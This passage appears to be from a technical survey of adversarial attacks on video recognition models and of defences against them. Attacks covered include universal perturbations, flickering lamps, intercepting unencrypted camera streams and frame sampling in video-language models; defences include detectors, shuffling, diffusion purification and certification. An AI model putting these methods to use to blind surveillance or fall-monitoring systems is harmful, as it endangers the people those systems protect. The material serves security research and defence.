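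In the twelve untargeted tests, where any wrong label counts as success, AstFocus always had the highest success rate and used 7% to 65% fewer queries than the next best attack. V-BAD needed fewer queries than GEO-TRAP in ten of these tests, but GEO-TRAP needed fewer in all twelve targeted tests. Perhaps disrupting a video's appearance is enough to stop a model from predicting the correct label, while making it predict one particular action also requires a consistent pattern over time.

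These results come from the paper that introduced AstFocus, and its test rules differ from those in the earlier papers. Wei and colleagues stopped each attack after 15,000 queries, or 30,000 for targeted attacks, and included failed attempts in the average. Jiang and colleagues allowed 300,000 queries and averaged only the successes, so V-BAD's figures in the two papers aren't comparable. The lower limit also puts the heuristic attack at a disadvantage, because it needed a median of 12,940 queries on C3D in its own test.

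### Whether viewers notice

A single frame lasts 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, which suggests that viewers may miss even a fairly strong change. Hwang and colleagues tested this by showing 15 people an original clip and an altered one for three seconds each and asking whether they noticed a difference. The participants also compared the altered frames with the originals as still pictures.

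People easily saw the stronger changes in the still pictures but hardly ever noticed them in the clips, where they reported a difference less often than they did for pairs of identical clips. They easily noticed a different attack that makes the video flicker by shifting the overall colour of every frame.

This is good evidence that a brief change can go unnoticed, although the test used only four videos. It doesn't settle whether a change to one frame is harder to see than faint noise throughout the clip, because nobody in these studies asked viewers to compare the two. The flickering attack can't stand in for faint noise because it changes the colour of the whole picture over time, which is much more noticeable.

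An average over the whole clip hides how strong the change is where it occurs, so the numerical measures can't settle the question either. In tests on the C3D model with UCF-101 videos, limiting the heuristic attack to selected frames and regions lowered the average change over the whole clip from 4.25 to 3.03, but raised the average within the altered areas from 4.25 to 5.52. Wei and colleagues judged that the altered frames in their 2018 experiments looked the same as the originals, but they didn't test this with viewers.

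Whether people notice an altered frame also depends on how they view the video. Someone who pauses on the frame, or sees it as a thumbnail, has as much time to notice the change as they would in a photograph.

Mu and colleagues found that compressing a video and decompressing it again can remove added noise, so a change that viewers can't see may not reach the model. Their own attack, which moves pixels, survived compression better. An attacker who has to upload a compressed file may therefore do better to move pixels, even if the frame looks slightly shaky, than to make a fainter change.

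## Attacks on live video streams

Changing a few well-chosen frames works on a finished clip because the attacker can study the clip before altering it. In a live stream, the attacker has to alter each frame without knowing what the next ones will show. The attacker also has little time to compute each change. At 25 frames per second and 100 gradient steps per frame, an attacker would need 2,500 gradient computations every second.

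Li, Neupane and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, prepare a universal perturbation in advance and add it to whatever the camera records, which avoids computing one during the stream. The attack is white-box, and the attacker must also be able to alter the stream on its way from the camera, using malware or by intercepting network traffic.

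Such an attacker could also replace the stream with old footage, but that is harder to hide. Someone who wants a care home's monitoring system to miss a resident's fall doesn't know when the fall will happen, so the old footage would have to run for long periods on every camera. It would also have to match the people and the weather.

### Where the clip begins

A classifier for live video usually works on a sliding window. The C3D model, for example, labels 16 frames at a time. The attacker may know the window's length but not the frame on which it starts. Even if the first window lines up with the attacker's 16-frame noise pattern, later ones may not. If a new window starts every eight frames, every second window begins halfway through the pattern.

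Suppose a classifier takes four frames, and changing their brightness by a, b, c and d changes the score for the correct action by 3a − b + c + d. The label changes if the score falls by at least 20. With a budget of 8, the best pattern is −8, +8, −8, −8. The attacker repeats it throughout the stream, and the result depends on where the classifier cuts:

| Clip starts at | Noise in the clip | Change in score |
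|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | −8, +8, −8, −8 | −48 |
| Frame 2 | +8, −8, −8, −8 | +16 |
| Frame 3 | −8, −8, −8, +8 | −16 |
| Frame 4 | −8, −8, +8, −8 | −16 |

The attack works for only one of the clip's four starting points, and for another it makes the classifier more confident in the correct label. Darkening every frame by 8 lowers the score by only 32, but it does so wherever the clip starts.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in C3D. They computed ordinary perturbations for overlapping clips and compared the noise that a frame received at different positions. The noise for a frame at the fifth position in a clip had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the noise for the same frame at the ninth position.

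### Noise that works at every shift

The attack uses a generator, a network trained to produce noise that works at every alignment. The generator turns 100 random numbers into 16 frames of noise that change no pixel value by more than 10/255. A second step shifts the noise by 0 to 15 frames, moving frames that fall off one end to the other. C3D then classifies training clips with the shifted noise added, and its gradients are used to update the generator.

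The attacker also wants most of the classifier's output to look normal. If archery, crawling and cycling all get wrong labels, someone will probably investigate. The generator therefore learns to hide one target action and spare the rest:

minimise Σₒ [ λ · Σ −log(1 − Q(x + pₒ)) + Σ −log Q(x′ + pₒ) ]

Here pₒ is the noise shifted by o frames, and Q is the probability that C3D assigns to the correct label. The first inner sum covers clips x of the target action and is small when C3D misclassifies them. The second covers clips x′ of all other actions and is small when C3D classifies them correctly. A larger λ gives more weight to making C3D misclassify the target action.

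When the target was "applying lipstick" and the clip boundaries were known, C3D correctly classified only 45.2% of clips of other actions under noise trained without the second sum. Adding the second sum raised this to 88.0%, and C3D still misclassified about 84% of the lipstick clips.

The next table averages the results over all alignments, for one action from UCF-101 and one from Jester, a collection of short clips showing 27 hand gestures:

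| Noise | Lipstick clips misclassified | Other actions correct | "Sliding hand right" misclassified | Other gestures correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 91.8% | 12.9% | 90.4% |
| Trained for one alignment | 68.3% | 84.2% | 52.4% | 82.4% |
| Trained for every shift | 84.0% | 87.5% | 85.1% | 81.0% |
| Same noise on every frame | 87.6% | 83.4% | 84.6% | 80.0% |

The paper later swaps the 84.0% and 87.5% figures, so the small differences between the last two rows on UCF-101 mean little. Training for every shift still clearly helps, especially on gestures.

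Repeating one frame of noise works well on UCF-101, probably because many of its actions are recognisable from a single picture. Gestures depend more on movement, and the same change to every frame cancels out wherever a network compares one frame with the next. It is still easy to make the network misclassify "sliding hand right", because "sliding two fingers right" involves nearly the same movement. No other gesture involves a movement like "shaking hand", and there the repeated frame made the network misclassify 70.9% of target clips, compared with 79.0% for noise that varies over time. The repeated frame also left only 54.8% of the other gestures correctly labelled, so the attack would be easy to notice in the classifier's output.

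If the noise is the same on every frame, the attacker may not need access to the stream. Li and colleagues suggest printing the noise on transparent film and sticking the film to the camera lens, but they didn't test this.

### One colour shift per frame

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, use a much simpler pattern that an attacker can produce with a lamp. Their white-box attack adds a single colour offset, made up of a red, a green and a blue value, to every pixel of a frame, and only this offset varies from frame to frame. For the version of I3D they attacked, which takes 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, that gives 270 free values, compared with 13,547,520 if every pixel could be changed independently.

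The attack minimises the usual adversarial loss plus two penalties. Let δₜ be the colour shift in frame t, and T the number of frames. The first penalty, which they call thickness, measures the strength of the shifts:

D₁ = (1/3T) · Σₜ ‖δₜ‖²

The second, roughness, measures how they change over time:

D₂ = (1/3T) · Σₜ ( ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖² + ‖δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁‖² )

The first part of D₂ penalises any difference between neighbouring frames, which a viewer sees as flicker. The second part penalises sudden reversals, such as a single bright flash. Both treat the last frame as the neighbour of the first, because the pattern repeats.

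A pattern that shifts all three colours equally, by +2 and −2 in alternate frames, has a thickness of 4 and a roughness of 16 + 64 = 80. A slower pattern of 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, −2 has a thickness of 6 and a roughness of 4 + 4 = 8. An attacker who mainly wants to reduce flicker would choose the slower pattern, even though it is stronger.

The adversarial loss drops to zero once the wrong label leads by a small margin. After that, the search works only on making the pattern less visible. In one example, the label changed at step 40, and by step 600 the search had reduced the pattern's strength and roughness while keeping the wrong label ahead by 0.05.

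The results on I3D show how much stronger the pattern has to be when the attacker doesn't know the video. The last two columns give average absolute values as a share of the full brightness range, so 1% is about 2.6 steps out of 255:

| Pattern computed for | Videos misclassified | Strength | Change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video | 100% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| One action | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
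| Any video | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Any video, any alignment | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

A pattern made for one known video is faint, but an attack on a live stream needs one that shifts colours by an average of 46 steps, far beyond the usual limit of 8 for attacks on images.

Even a random flicker does a lot of damage at that strength. With shifts of up to 20% of the range, a pattern optimised to work on any video fooled I3D on 93.0% of videos, and a random pattern that jumped between the same extremes fooled it on 48.0%. With a 5% limit, the figures were 26.2% and 12.2%. Patterns also transferred between models to some extent. One computed on the model R(2+1)D fooled another model, R3D, on 74.6% of videos, compared with 54.6% for random jumps.

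### Smooth noise in three dimensions

*Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents U3D, an attack that keeps the noise weak without access to the target model. U3D uses formulas from computer graphics for drawing natural-looking textures such as clouds. Each formula gives a value for every position (x, y) and time t, and the values change gradually across x, y and t. One version has five adjustable numbers, including separate wavelengths for width, height and time, and the other version has three adjustable numbers.

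The attacker tunes these few numbers on a substitute model to push the outputs of its inner layers as far as possible from their values on the unaltered video, on average over many videos and all time shifts. Disturbing the features that models share should help the attack transfer to other models. The search needs no gradients. It keeps a group of candidate settings and moves each towards the best ones found so far.

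Xie and colleagues tuned U3D on C3D with 500 clips from HMDB-51, and then tested it on other videos and models with a budget of 8/255. UCF-Crime is a collection of 1,900 long surveillance videos, on which the models look for events such as accidents and shootings. The table gives the success rates:

| Noise | C3D, UCF-101 | C3D, UCF-Crime | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, UCF-Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random value for each pixel | 5.3% | 9.1% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
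| Smooth, untuned | 43.2% | 52.6% | 40.3% | 51.8% |
| Li and colleagues' generator | 80.2% | 83.6% | 54.4% | 45.8% |
| Smooth, three numbers tuned | 85.4% | 93.4% | 82.9% | 90.2% |

Noise from the generator, which was trained against C3D, lost much of its effect on I3D, while U3D lost very little. Settings picked at random fooled both models on 40% to 53% of videos, so about half of U3D's success comes from the smooth texture alone and requires no substitute model. Up to 4,000 queries to the target improved the results only slightly. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) instead uses image models to generate universal video perturbations.

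### What viewers notice

A slightly wrong pixel is easier to notice in a video than in a photograph, because the viewer can compare each frame with the next. If a camera films a plain wall and an attacker adds fresh noise of up to 8 steps, up or down, to every frame, a pixel can jump by 16 steps between frames and the wall may seem to shimmer. A colour drift could cover the same 16 steps over 90 frames by changing one step about every sixth frame, which looks more like the change in light from a passing cloud.

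Pony and colleagues compared two flicker patterns for a clip of someone juggling. One had an average strength of 3.0% and changed by 4.8% between frames. The other had an average strength of 7.5% but changed by only 2.2%. They judged the stronger pattern less noticeable, but this was their own impression and they didn't test it with viewers. They also acknowledge that their universal pattern is visible. The 15 viewers in Hwang and colleagues' study easily noticed this general kind of flicker.

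There is better evidence that viewers hardly notice U3D's noise. Xie and colleagues sent pairs of videos to 87 students and asked whether the two videos in each pair looked different. The 74 students who replied reported a difference in 3.6% of the 386 pairs with a video altered by U3D and in 2.0% of the 354 identical pairs. They noticed a difference in 85.4% of the pairs with a video altered by Li and colleagues' method.

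The gap is surprisingly large, because the two kinds of noise have similar limits (8/255 and 10/255). Li and colleagues had called their noise nearly imperceptible but hadn't tested it on viewers. Their noise for UCF-101 hardly changes from frame to frame, so shimmer probably doesn't explain the gap. A fixed pattern may stand out because it stays still while the scene moves behind it, like dirt on a window. Practice could also explain part of the gap, if the students judged this noise second and had learned what to look for.

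For some systems, it doesn't matter whether an attack is visible, because nobody watches the stream. Even if a guard is watching, the attack may go unrecognised. Pony and colleagues point out that people may see a flicker and not connect it with an attack. A faulty lamp is a more obvious explanation.

### Compression, frame rates and cameras

A perturbation added to a live stream must still work after any processing between the attacker and the classifier. Xie and colleagues tested how an attacker might inject U3D into a surveillance network, using one computer as the camera, one as the server and a third to intercept the unencrypted stream between them. The third computer decoded the video, added the noise and compressed the result with the common H.264 format at about 350 kilobits per second. Decoding and compressing added a delay of about 0.3 seconds. Generating the noise took about 0.015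 seconds per frame, less than the 0.04 seconds available at 25 frames per second. Xie and colleagues cite surveys that found 4.6 million unencrypted cameras exposed on networks. Encrypting and authenticating the stream would block this attack, but not attacks that use a film on the lens or a lamp in the room.

Compression this strong should discard most noise that changes with every frame. At 350 kilobits and 25 frames per second, each frame gets 14,000 bits. If the picture is 320 by 240 pixels, it has 230,400 colour values, so recording just whether the noise raised or lowered each value would take more than 16 times the bits available for the whole frame. A colour shift should survive better because it needs only three numbers per frame, and so should noise that stays the same, because it needs to be sent only once. Smooth textures such as U3D's should also survive better than fine grain,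 because video compression removes fine detail first. These are expectations rather than measured success rates. Attacks can also target the compression itself, as *NetFlick* (2023) does by aiming flickering perturbations at video compression systems based on neural networks.

Changes in frame rate cause a different problem, because training the noise to work at every shift doesn't make it work when frames are missing. If the system in the four-frame example drops every second frame, the clip receives either −8 four times, which lowers the score by 32, or +8, −8, +8, −8, which raises it by 32. Constant noise is unaffected, and noise that changes slowly should be affected less than noise that changes abruptly.

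A lamp and a camera can also run at different speeds. If a lamp plays a 90-step pattern at 25 steps per second and the camera records 30 frames per second, a 90-frame clip lasts three seconds and covers only 75 of the steps.

Pony and colleagues tried their flickering attack with a real lamp, a colour LED bulb that a computer controlled over Wi-Fi. A camera filmed the room at 25 frames per second, and I3D labelled the last 90 frames twice a second. The physical set-up required several adjustments:

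- A lamp can't give off negative light, so they set its normal brightness to about half the maximum and varied it in both directions.
- The bulb took time to change colour, so the pattern had to be smooth.
- The camera's red, green and blue sensors each responded partly to the bulb's other colours, so they measured this overlap and corrected for it.
- Nobody could synchronise the lamp with the classifier's clips, so the pattern had to work at any alignment.

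In one test, they filmed the scene without the attack and computed a pattern for that recording. They then played the pattern in a similar scene, with the person in a different position and different clothes. I3D's classification changed from "ironing" to "drawing". The effect built up and faded with a delay because replacing all 90 frames takes 3.6 seconds. They also demonstrated a universal pattern, which was made without any knowledge of the scene and was visible to people in the room.

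These tests show that a lamp can fool a video classifier without any access to the stream, but they consist of example videos and don't give a success rate. They also used only one room and one camera, so they leave out many conditions that could make the attack fail. Many cameras read each frame row by row, so if the lamp changes partway through, the top and bottom of the frame can have different colour shifts. Automatic exposure and white balance could be a greater obstacle, because they correct gradual changes in brightness and colour, which viewers are least likely to notice. An attacker could make the lamp change faster than the camera adjusts, but the flicker would then be easier to see.

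## Defending video classifiers

Consecutive frames of a video usually show nearly the same scene, so a defender can check each frame against its neighbours. But the extra frames also help attackers, and they make most defences slower to train, run and test.

### Comparing each frame with a prediction

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that predicts what a frame should look like. It estimates the optical flow between an earlier frame and the current one (how far and in which direction each part of the picture has moved), then moves the earlier frame's pixels accordingly to make a "pseudo-frame". It runs the protected model on both the pseudo-frame and the real one, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much.

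Suppose a camera pans and the picture moves three pixels to the left between two frames. Shifting the earlier frame by the same amount produces a pseudo-frame, a good copy of the current frame, and the model should give both the same output. If an attacker computed separate noise for each frame, the pseudo-frame carries the earlier frame's noise, shifted three pixels. That noise is unlikely to cause the same error as the current frame's noise, so the outputs will probably differ.

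For action recognition, AdvIT replaces every frame of the clip with a pseudo-frame and compares the probabilities p that the model gives for the original with the probabilities q for the replacement:

D = Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q)

D is zero if the probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. With two possible actions, if a model gives "running" a probability of 90% on the original and 88% on the replacement, D is about 0.004. If the probability on the replacement is 50%, D is about 0.88.

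Xiao and colleagues report that AdvIT detected more than 95% of adversarial frames and took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. Only the fastest times would keep up with a live stream at 25 frames per second. Stronger noise was harder to detect in some tasks. When the task was locating objects and AdvIT used one earlier frame, the chance that it would score an attacked frame as more suspicious than an ordinary one fell from 98.3% with changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 to 83.5% with changes of up to 32. With five earlier frames, the chance was 95.2% even for the strongest noise.

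AdvIT has difficulty detecting attacks that stay consistent over time. If the noise moves with the scene, the pseudo-frame has the noise in the right place, and the model makes the same error on both frames. A slow colour drift has a similar effect, because the pseudo-frame has almost the same colour as the real one. Pony and colleagues avoided concentrating their flickering attack in a few frames, partly because that would make it easier to detect. AdvIT's test on action recognition used the 2018 attack by Wei and colleagues, which concentrates its changes in a few frames.

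Xiao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker looks for a change to the current frame that produces the chosen wrong output on both that frame and the pseudo-frames. Because AdvIT can add random disturbances to the optical flow, the attacker averages over 30 of these disturbances for the pseudo-frames. They report that the detection rate stayed almost the same.

That attack was limited, though, because it optimised only the current frame, and a pseudo-frame consists of pixels from an earlier one. Changing the current frame can move the earlier pixels to the wrong places, but it can't add noise to them. A stronger attacker would optimise all the frames together so that the noise moves with the scene.

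The optical flow network is another possible target. In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) fooled such networks, even with a printed pattern placed in a real scene. They found older flow methods robust to these attacks. Xiao and colleagues found that noise made against one flow estimator rarely worked on another, so a defender could switch methods. Switching wouldn't help against noise that moves with the scene, because that attack works best when the flow estimate is correct.

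AdvIT detects an attack but doesn't recover the correct label. *PAT*, a paper on a later detector, describes an alternative that labels each frame separately and flags any frame whose label differs from its neighbours'. A system can then rebuild the flagged frames from clean ones nearby. This method suits attacks on a single frame, but it can't detect an attack that gives every frame the same wrong label.

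### Shuffling the frames

In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) based a defence on the finding that action-recognition models can often label a clip correctly even when it shows no motion. They took 1,900 clips from Kinetics-400 that four convolutional models all labelled correctly. When they replaced every frame in a clip with copies of a single frame, removing all motion, the models still labelled 62% to 69% of the clips correctly. Accuracy was higher still when they kept all the frames but shuffled them randomly.

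Objects and backgrounds explain most of this. A horse, a rider and a farm are enough to identify horse riding, whatever the order of the frames. A clip labelled "eating chips", which showed a hand and a wooden wall, was much harder to recognise after shuffling. In artificial clips where only the direction of movement revealed the label, shuffling all the frames cut accuracy to 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

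Adversarial noise is less robust to reordering. An iterative gradient attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced the four models' accuracy to between 0.3% and 8.3%. Shuffling the attacked clips raised accuracy above 50% for every model except X3D.

The noise's effect depends on its sequence and position. When the attacker had to use the same noise on every frame, the accuracy of I3D, one of the four models, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. When Hwang and colleagues filled a clip with copies of one attacked frame, I3D's accuracy was 61.1%, not far below the 69.1% for copies of a clean frame.

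The defence builds a new clip by copying short runs of frames from nearby positions. For I3D, each run has four frames and starts up to three frames before or after the position it fills. Positions 9 to 12 might receive frames 7 to 10, and positions 13 to 16 might receive frames 16 to 19. The classifier labels ten such versions of the clip and combines the results. This table shows the accuracy with the defence in place:

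| Model | Unaltered | Iterative gradient attack | Flickering attack | One-frame attack | Attack designed for shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 94.1% | 82.8% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 70.3% | 71.2% | 86.5% | 74.3% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 37.6% | 73.3% | 48.3% | 52.2% |

The defence worked least well on X3D, where noise made for one frame also works on nearby frames, so moving the noise weakens the attack less. Denoised smoothing, an image defence that cleans noisy copies of the input and then classifies them, did much better on X3D, scoring 74.4% under the iterative attack.

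The results in the last column are suspicious. The attack used there averages the gradient over many random shuffles, so it should do at least as well as an attack that ignores the defence, yet every model was more accurate against it than against the ordinary iterative attack. Hwang and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible orders for the attack to cover. But an attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the higher figures show only that this attack searched poorly.

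In *VideoPure*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested shuffling on two convolutional models, SlowFast and a non-local network. Accuracy was 74–86% under a PGD attack that ignored the shuffling. It fell to 4–13% when the attacker used BPDA to compute the gradient as if shuffling left the clip unchanged. Under AutoAttack, only one of 30 clips kept its correct label.

Even an attacker who doesn't know about the shuffling can beat it. One attack combines gradients from differently ordered versions of a clip, so its noise depends less on the order. It also reduced accuracy to between 4% and 13%. Attackers on live streams had already solved a similar problem by making noise that works wherever the clip begins.

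### The cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training is very slow on video, although it doesn't depend on confusing the attacker's search. Suppose a developer trains on 32-frame clips and uses seven attack steps. Each step takes one forward and backward pass through the network, and the training update takes another, so each clip needs eight passes instead of the usual one. If each frame takes as much computation as a photograph does in an image network, one clip takes as much as 32 × 8 = 256 ordinary training passes on an image.

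Adversarial training on images with the same seven steps also takes eight passes per example, so a video clip needs 32 times as many single-frame passes as an image. One run through the roughly 240,000 clips of Kinetics-400 would take about 61 million single-frame passes, compared with about 10 million for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

A single attack step reduces the eight passes to two. But *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) warns of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the single-step attack but not stronger ones. This can happen when the network's gradient becomes misleading for a single large step. The paper proposes a fast training method for video and reports that it takes less time than an earlier form of video adversarial training, with better accuracy and robustness.

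Training against one kind of attack gives limited protection against others. A video attacker might add faint noise everywhere or put a strong pattern only around the border of each frame, and the two attacks affect the network's internal values differently. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (Lo and Patel, 2020) addresses this by changing the network's batch normalisation layers, which keep values in a standard range by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread.

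Lo and Patel normalise different types of input separately, so each type has its own average and spread. Shared normalisation can fit both clean and attacked clips badly. If the values at one layer average 0 for clean clips and 4 for attacked ones, a normalisation layer trained on equal numbers of both subtracts 2 and centres neither group. With separate normalisation, however, the network must choose the right one for a clip of unknown type, which gives an adaptive attacker another step to target.

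### Purifying a clip with a diffusion model

VideoPure cleans each clip with a diffusion model, which learns to generate video by removing noise in small steps. A purifier can add enough noise to cover an attacker's perturbation and then use the model to remove both, because the model has learned what clean video looks like.

Adding random noise destroys detail, and a clip is harder to rebuild than a single picture. VideoPure instead runs the diffusion model's denoising steps in reverse, adding the noise that the model predicts, so that it can later remove that noise and recover the clip. On its own, this would also restore the attacker's perturbation, so VideoPure uses the noise predicted for the first frame on every frame. Because that noise doesn't match the later frames, the process removes fine detail from them, including much of the perturbation, but keeps their overall structure.

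Next, VideoPure adjusts each reconstruction z* to

minimise λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖warp(z*ᵢ₊₁) − z*ᵢ‖₁ − λ₂ · ‖z − z*‖₂

where z is the diffusion model's compressed version of the input. The first term compares each frame with the next one after optical flow has moved it into place, which keeps neighbouring frames consistent. The second term has a minus sign, so it pushes the reconstruction away from the possibly altered input. The classifier then labels seven reconstructions from different stages of the process, and the most common label wins.

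Jiang and colleagues tested the parts separately on about 100 clips from UCF-101 that the undefended non-local network had labelled correctly, with a budget of 4/255:

| Version | Unaltered | PGD that ignores the defence | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed diffusion only | 98.0% | 36.6% | 13.9% |
| First frame's noise on every frame | 97.0% | 94.1% | 39.6% |
| The same, with voting | 97.0% | 95.1% | 69.3% |
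| The same, with adjustment but no voting | 89.1% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| Complete VideoPure | 96.0% | 94.1% | 100% |

The last column can't be a fair measure of robustness. The adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, left every clip correctly labelled, although the defence caused errors on 4% of clips even without an attack. The ordinary attack, which ignores the defence, fooled the classifier on 5.9% of clips. Adding the adjustment step made the model easier to fool with the ordinary attack but apparently almost impossible to fool with the adaptive one. At a budget of 16/255, the ordinary attack cut accuracy to 73.3%, while the adaptive attack still didn't fool the classifier on any clip.

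BPDA probably gives the attacker a misleading gradient because it computes the gradient as if purification left the clip almost unchanged, while the adjustment is designed to move the clip away from the input. DiffAttack, which estimates the gradient through the diffusion process more accurately, did better than PGD with BPDA in all four combinations of model and dataset, leaving 63% to 89% accuracy.

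Jiang and colleagues summarise robustness as the average over six attacks, but a real attacker would choose the one that works best. The lowest figure is therefore a more useful upper bound:

| Model and dataset | Average over six attacks | Lowest of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Non-local network, UCF-101 | 85.9% | 55.4% |
| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 78.9% | 63.4% |
| Non-local network, Kinetics-400 | 83.5% | 61.0% |
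| SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 80.8% | 66.0% |

The most successful attack in three of the four cases combines differently ordered versions of a clip and was not tailored to VideoPure. Jiang and colleagues think this attack disturbs the optical flow estimates that the adjustment depends on.

Accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.3% on 30 clips, compared with 26.7% for DiffPure, an earlier diffusion purifier designed for images. The test was small because a single component of AutoAttack took 10.3 hours per video. Someone who wants to get one particular video past a filter may be willing to wait that long.

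The black-box test used noise made against one model to attack the other, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Accuracy was 32.3% with no defence, 33.3% with shuffling, 48.7% with DiffPure and 50.8% with VideoPure. So even without access to the target model, an attacker with four times the usual budget fooled VideoPure on about half the clips.

VideoPure takes 8.5 seconds per 32-frame clip on one graphics card, compared with 37.8 seconds for DiffPure. The clip lasts about one second, so a live system would need several cards for each camera.

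### A guarantee spread over millions of values

A certificate would remove doubt about whether the attack used to test a defence was strong enough. *Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) extended randomised smoothing to video. The method takes overlapping sections of 64 or 128 frames, adds Gaussian noise to each, and combines the classifier's scores by taking their average or maximum. The label with the highest combined score gets one vote. The method repeats this 1,000 times and calculates the certified radius from the top label's share of the votes, as with images.

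The number of repetitions limits the radius. Joshi and colleagues allowed a failure probability of 0.001%, or 0.00001. Even if all 1,000 votes agree, the defender can only conclude that the label's true probability is at least 0.00001^(1/1000), or about 0.9886. With noise of standard deviation 1.0, the largest they used, the radius is then

R = 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.9886) ≈ 2.3

More repetitions would raise this limit, but memory was already a problem. A thousand copies of one 128-frame section contain 128,000 frames.

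An L2 radius of 2.3 is small for a video. The norm of a uniform change grows with the square root of the number of values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives a norm of about 12 on a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and about 69 on a 32-frame clip at the same resolution. Spread evenly over the clip, a change with norm 2.3 moves each value by about a quarter of 1/255, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary video file can store.

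The certificate is more useful against a change confined to a small area. A radius of 2.3 covers a change of 8 steps to every value in a square of 41 by 41 pixels in one frame. The same change to the whole frame has a norm of 12, which is well outside that radius.

Stronger noise would widen the certified radius, but a standard deviation of 1.0 already equals the full distance from black to white. To certify against a perturbation with a norm of 69 using 1,000 unanimous votes, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 30.

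In principle, redundancy between frames could make up for a clip's larger size. If nothing moves in a 32-frame clip, averaging the frames reduces random noise by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. The defender could then add 5.7 times as much noise as to a single image without losing accuracy, which would make the certified radius 5.7 times as large. The norm of an 8/255 change also grows by a factor of 5.7, from 12 to 69, so the clip would be as well protected as the image.

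Real scenes move, and the networks that Joshi and colleagues tested made only limited use of the extra frames in video. They found that Gaussian noise often caused "catastrophic decreases in accuracy" on video, and their certified radii were well below those for images. Longer sections of video gave better certificates, which suggests that the networks gained something from the redundancy between frames.

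The radii may also be overstated. The original proof assumes that the defender adds noise once, to the whole input, but Smooth-Reduce adds fresh noise to each overlapping section. Combining the sections can average out the noise but not the attacker's change, which is the same in every section that contains the altered frame. If that frame appears in four sections, the change across all of them has twice its original L2 norm, so the original proof supports only half the stated radius. Joshi and colleagues don't make this correction.

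### Redundancy compared with size

Results under adaptive attack suggest that redundancy between frames has so far helped defenders less than the larger size of video inputs has helped attackers. One comparison in the VideoPure paper favours redundancy. Jiang and colleagues ran DiffPure on the same clips with different diffusion models. Under PGD with BPDA, accuracy was 31.7% with the better of two image models, which clean each frame separately, and 72.3% with a model trained on video. But DiffPure adds random noise, and when the attacker averaged the gradient over many random draws, accuracy with the video model fell to 39.6%.

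VideoPure's upper bounds of 55% to 66% are also lower than the equivalent figure for images. At the same budget of 4/255, the best ImageNet model on RobustBench keeps the correct label on about 79% of the images it classifies correctly without an attack (62.12% out of 78.80%). The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, and the image model had adversarial training. But most of the attacks on VideoPure used only ten steps, and stronger attacks would probably widen the gap.

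Redundancy between frames gives the most protection when the attacker can alter only a few frames or has to compute the noise for each frame separately. An attacker who controls the whole clip can make noise that follows the scene or works in any frame order, and neighbouring frames then lead to the same wrong label.

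## Video-language models that see only sampled frames

A video-language model takes a video and a question and writes an answer. A long video has far more frames than the model can process at once, so it usually works from a small sample. Comparing neighbouring frames is of little use when the model skips most of them.

### How a long video becomes a short input

A ten-minute video at 30 frames per second contains 18,000 frames. If a model samples eight at even intervals, they are 75 seconds apart. With 32 frames, the gap is about 19 seconds. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, give 8, 16 and 32 as typical numbers of sampled frames. Instead of sampling evenly, some systems discard frames that look alike, or score frames for relevance to the user's question and keep the best.

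An image network then divides each chosen frame into a grid and turns each square into a vector, called a visual token. A 14 by 14 grid gives 196 tokens. Many models average each 2 by 2 block of tokens, which leaves 49. A small network converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer from the visual tokens and the question.

Compressing each frame into fewer tokens makes room for more frames. If a language model accepts 8,192 tokens and the text uses 192 of them, 8,000 remain for the video. That is enough for 40 frames at 196 tokens each, or 163 frames at 49. Newer models accept much longer inputs, but every extra token still takes computation.

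### What sampling does to an attack

Sampling defeats most attacks on a single frame. If an attacker alters one frame of the ten-minute video without knowing which eight the model will sample, the chance that the model sees the altered frame is 8 in 18,000, or 1 in 2,250. Even if the attacker alters a tenth of the frames at random, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that the model sees none of them.

An attacker can get around frame sampling by altering every frame. In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compute noise for one frame in each short stretch of video and copy it to the rest of that stretch. Adding this copying step to a simpler attack raised its success rate on LLaVA-NeXT-Video, an open model the attack hadn't been designed against, from 25.3% to 32.2%. Their full attack computes the noise on BLIP-2, a model that answers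 questions about still images. It succeeded on 45.5% to 74.9% of questions, depending on the target model.

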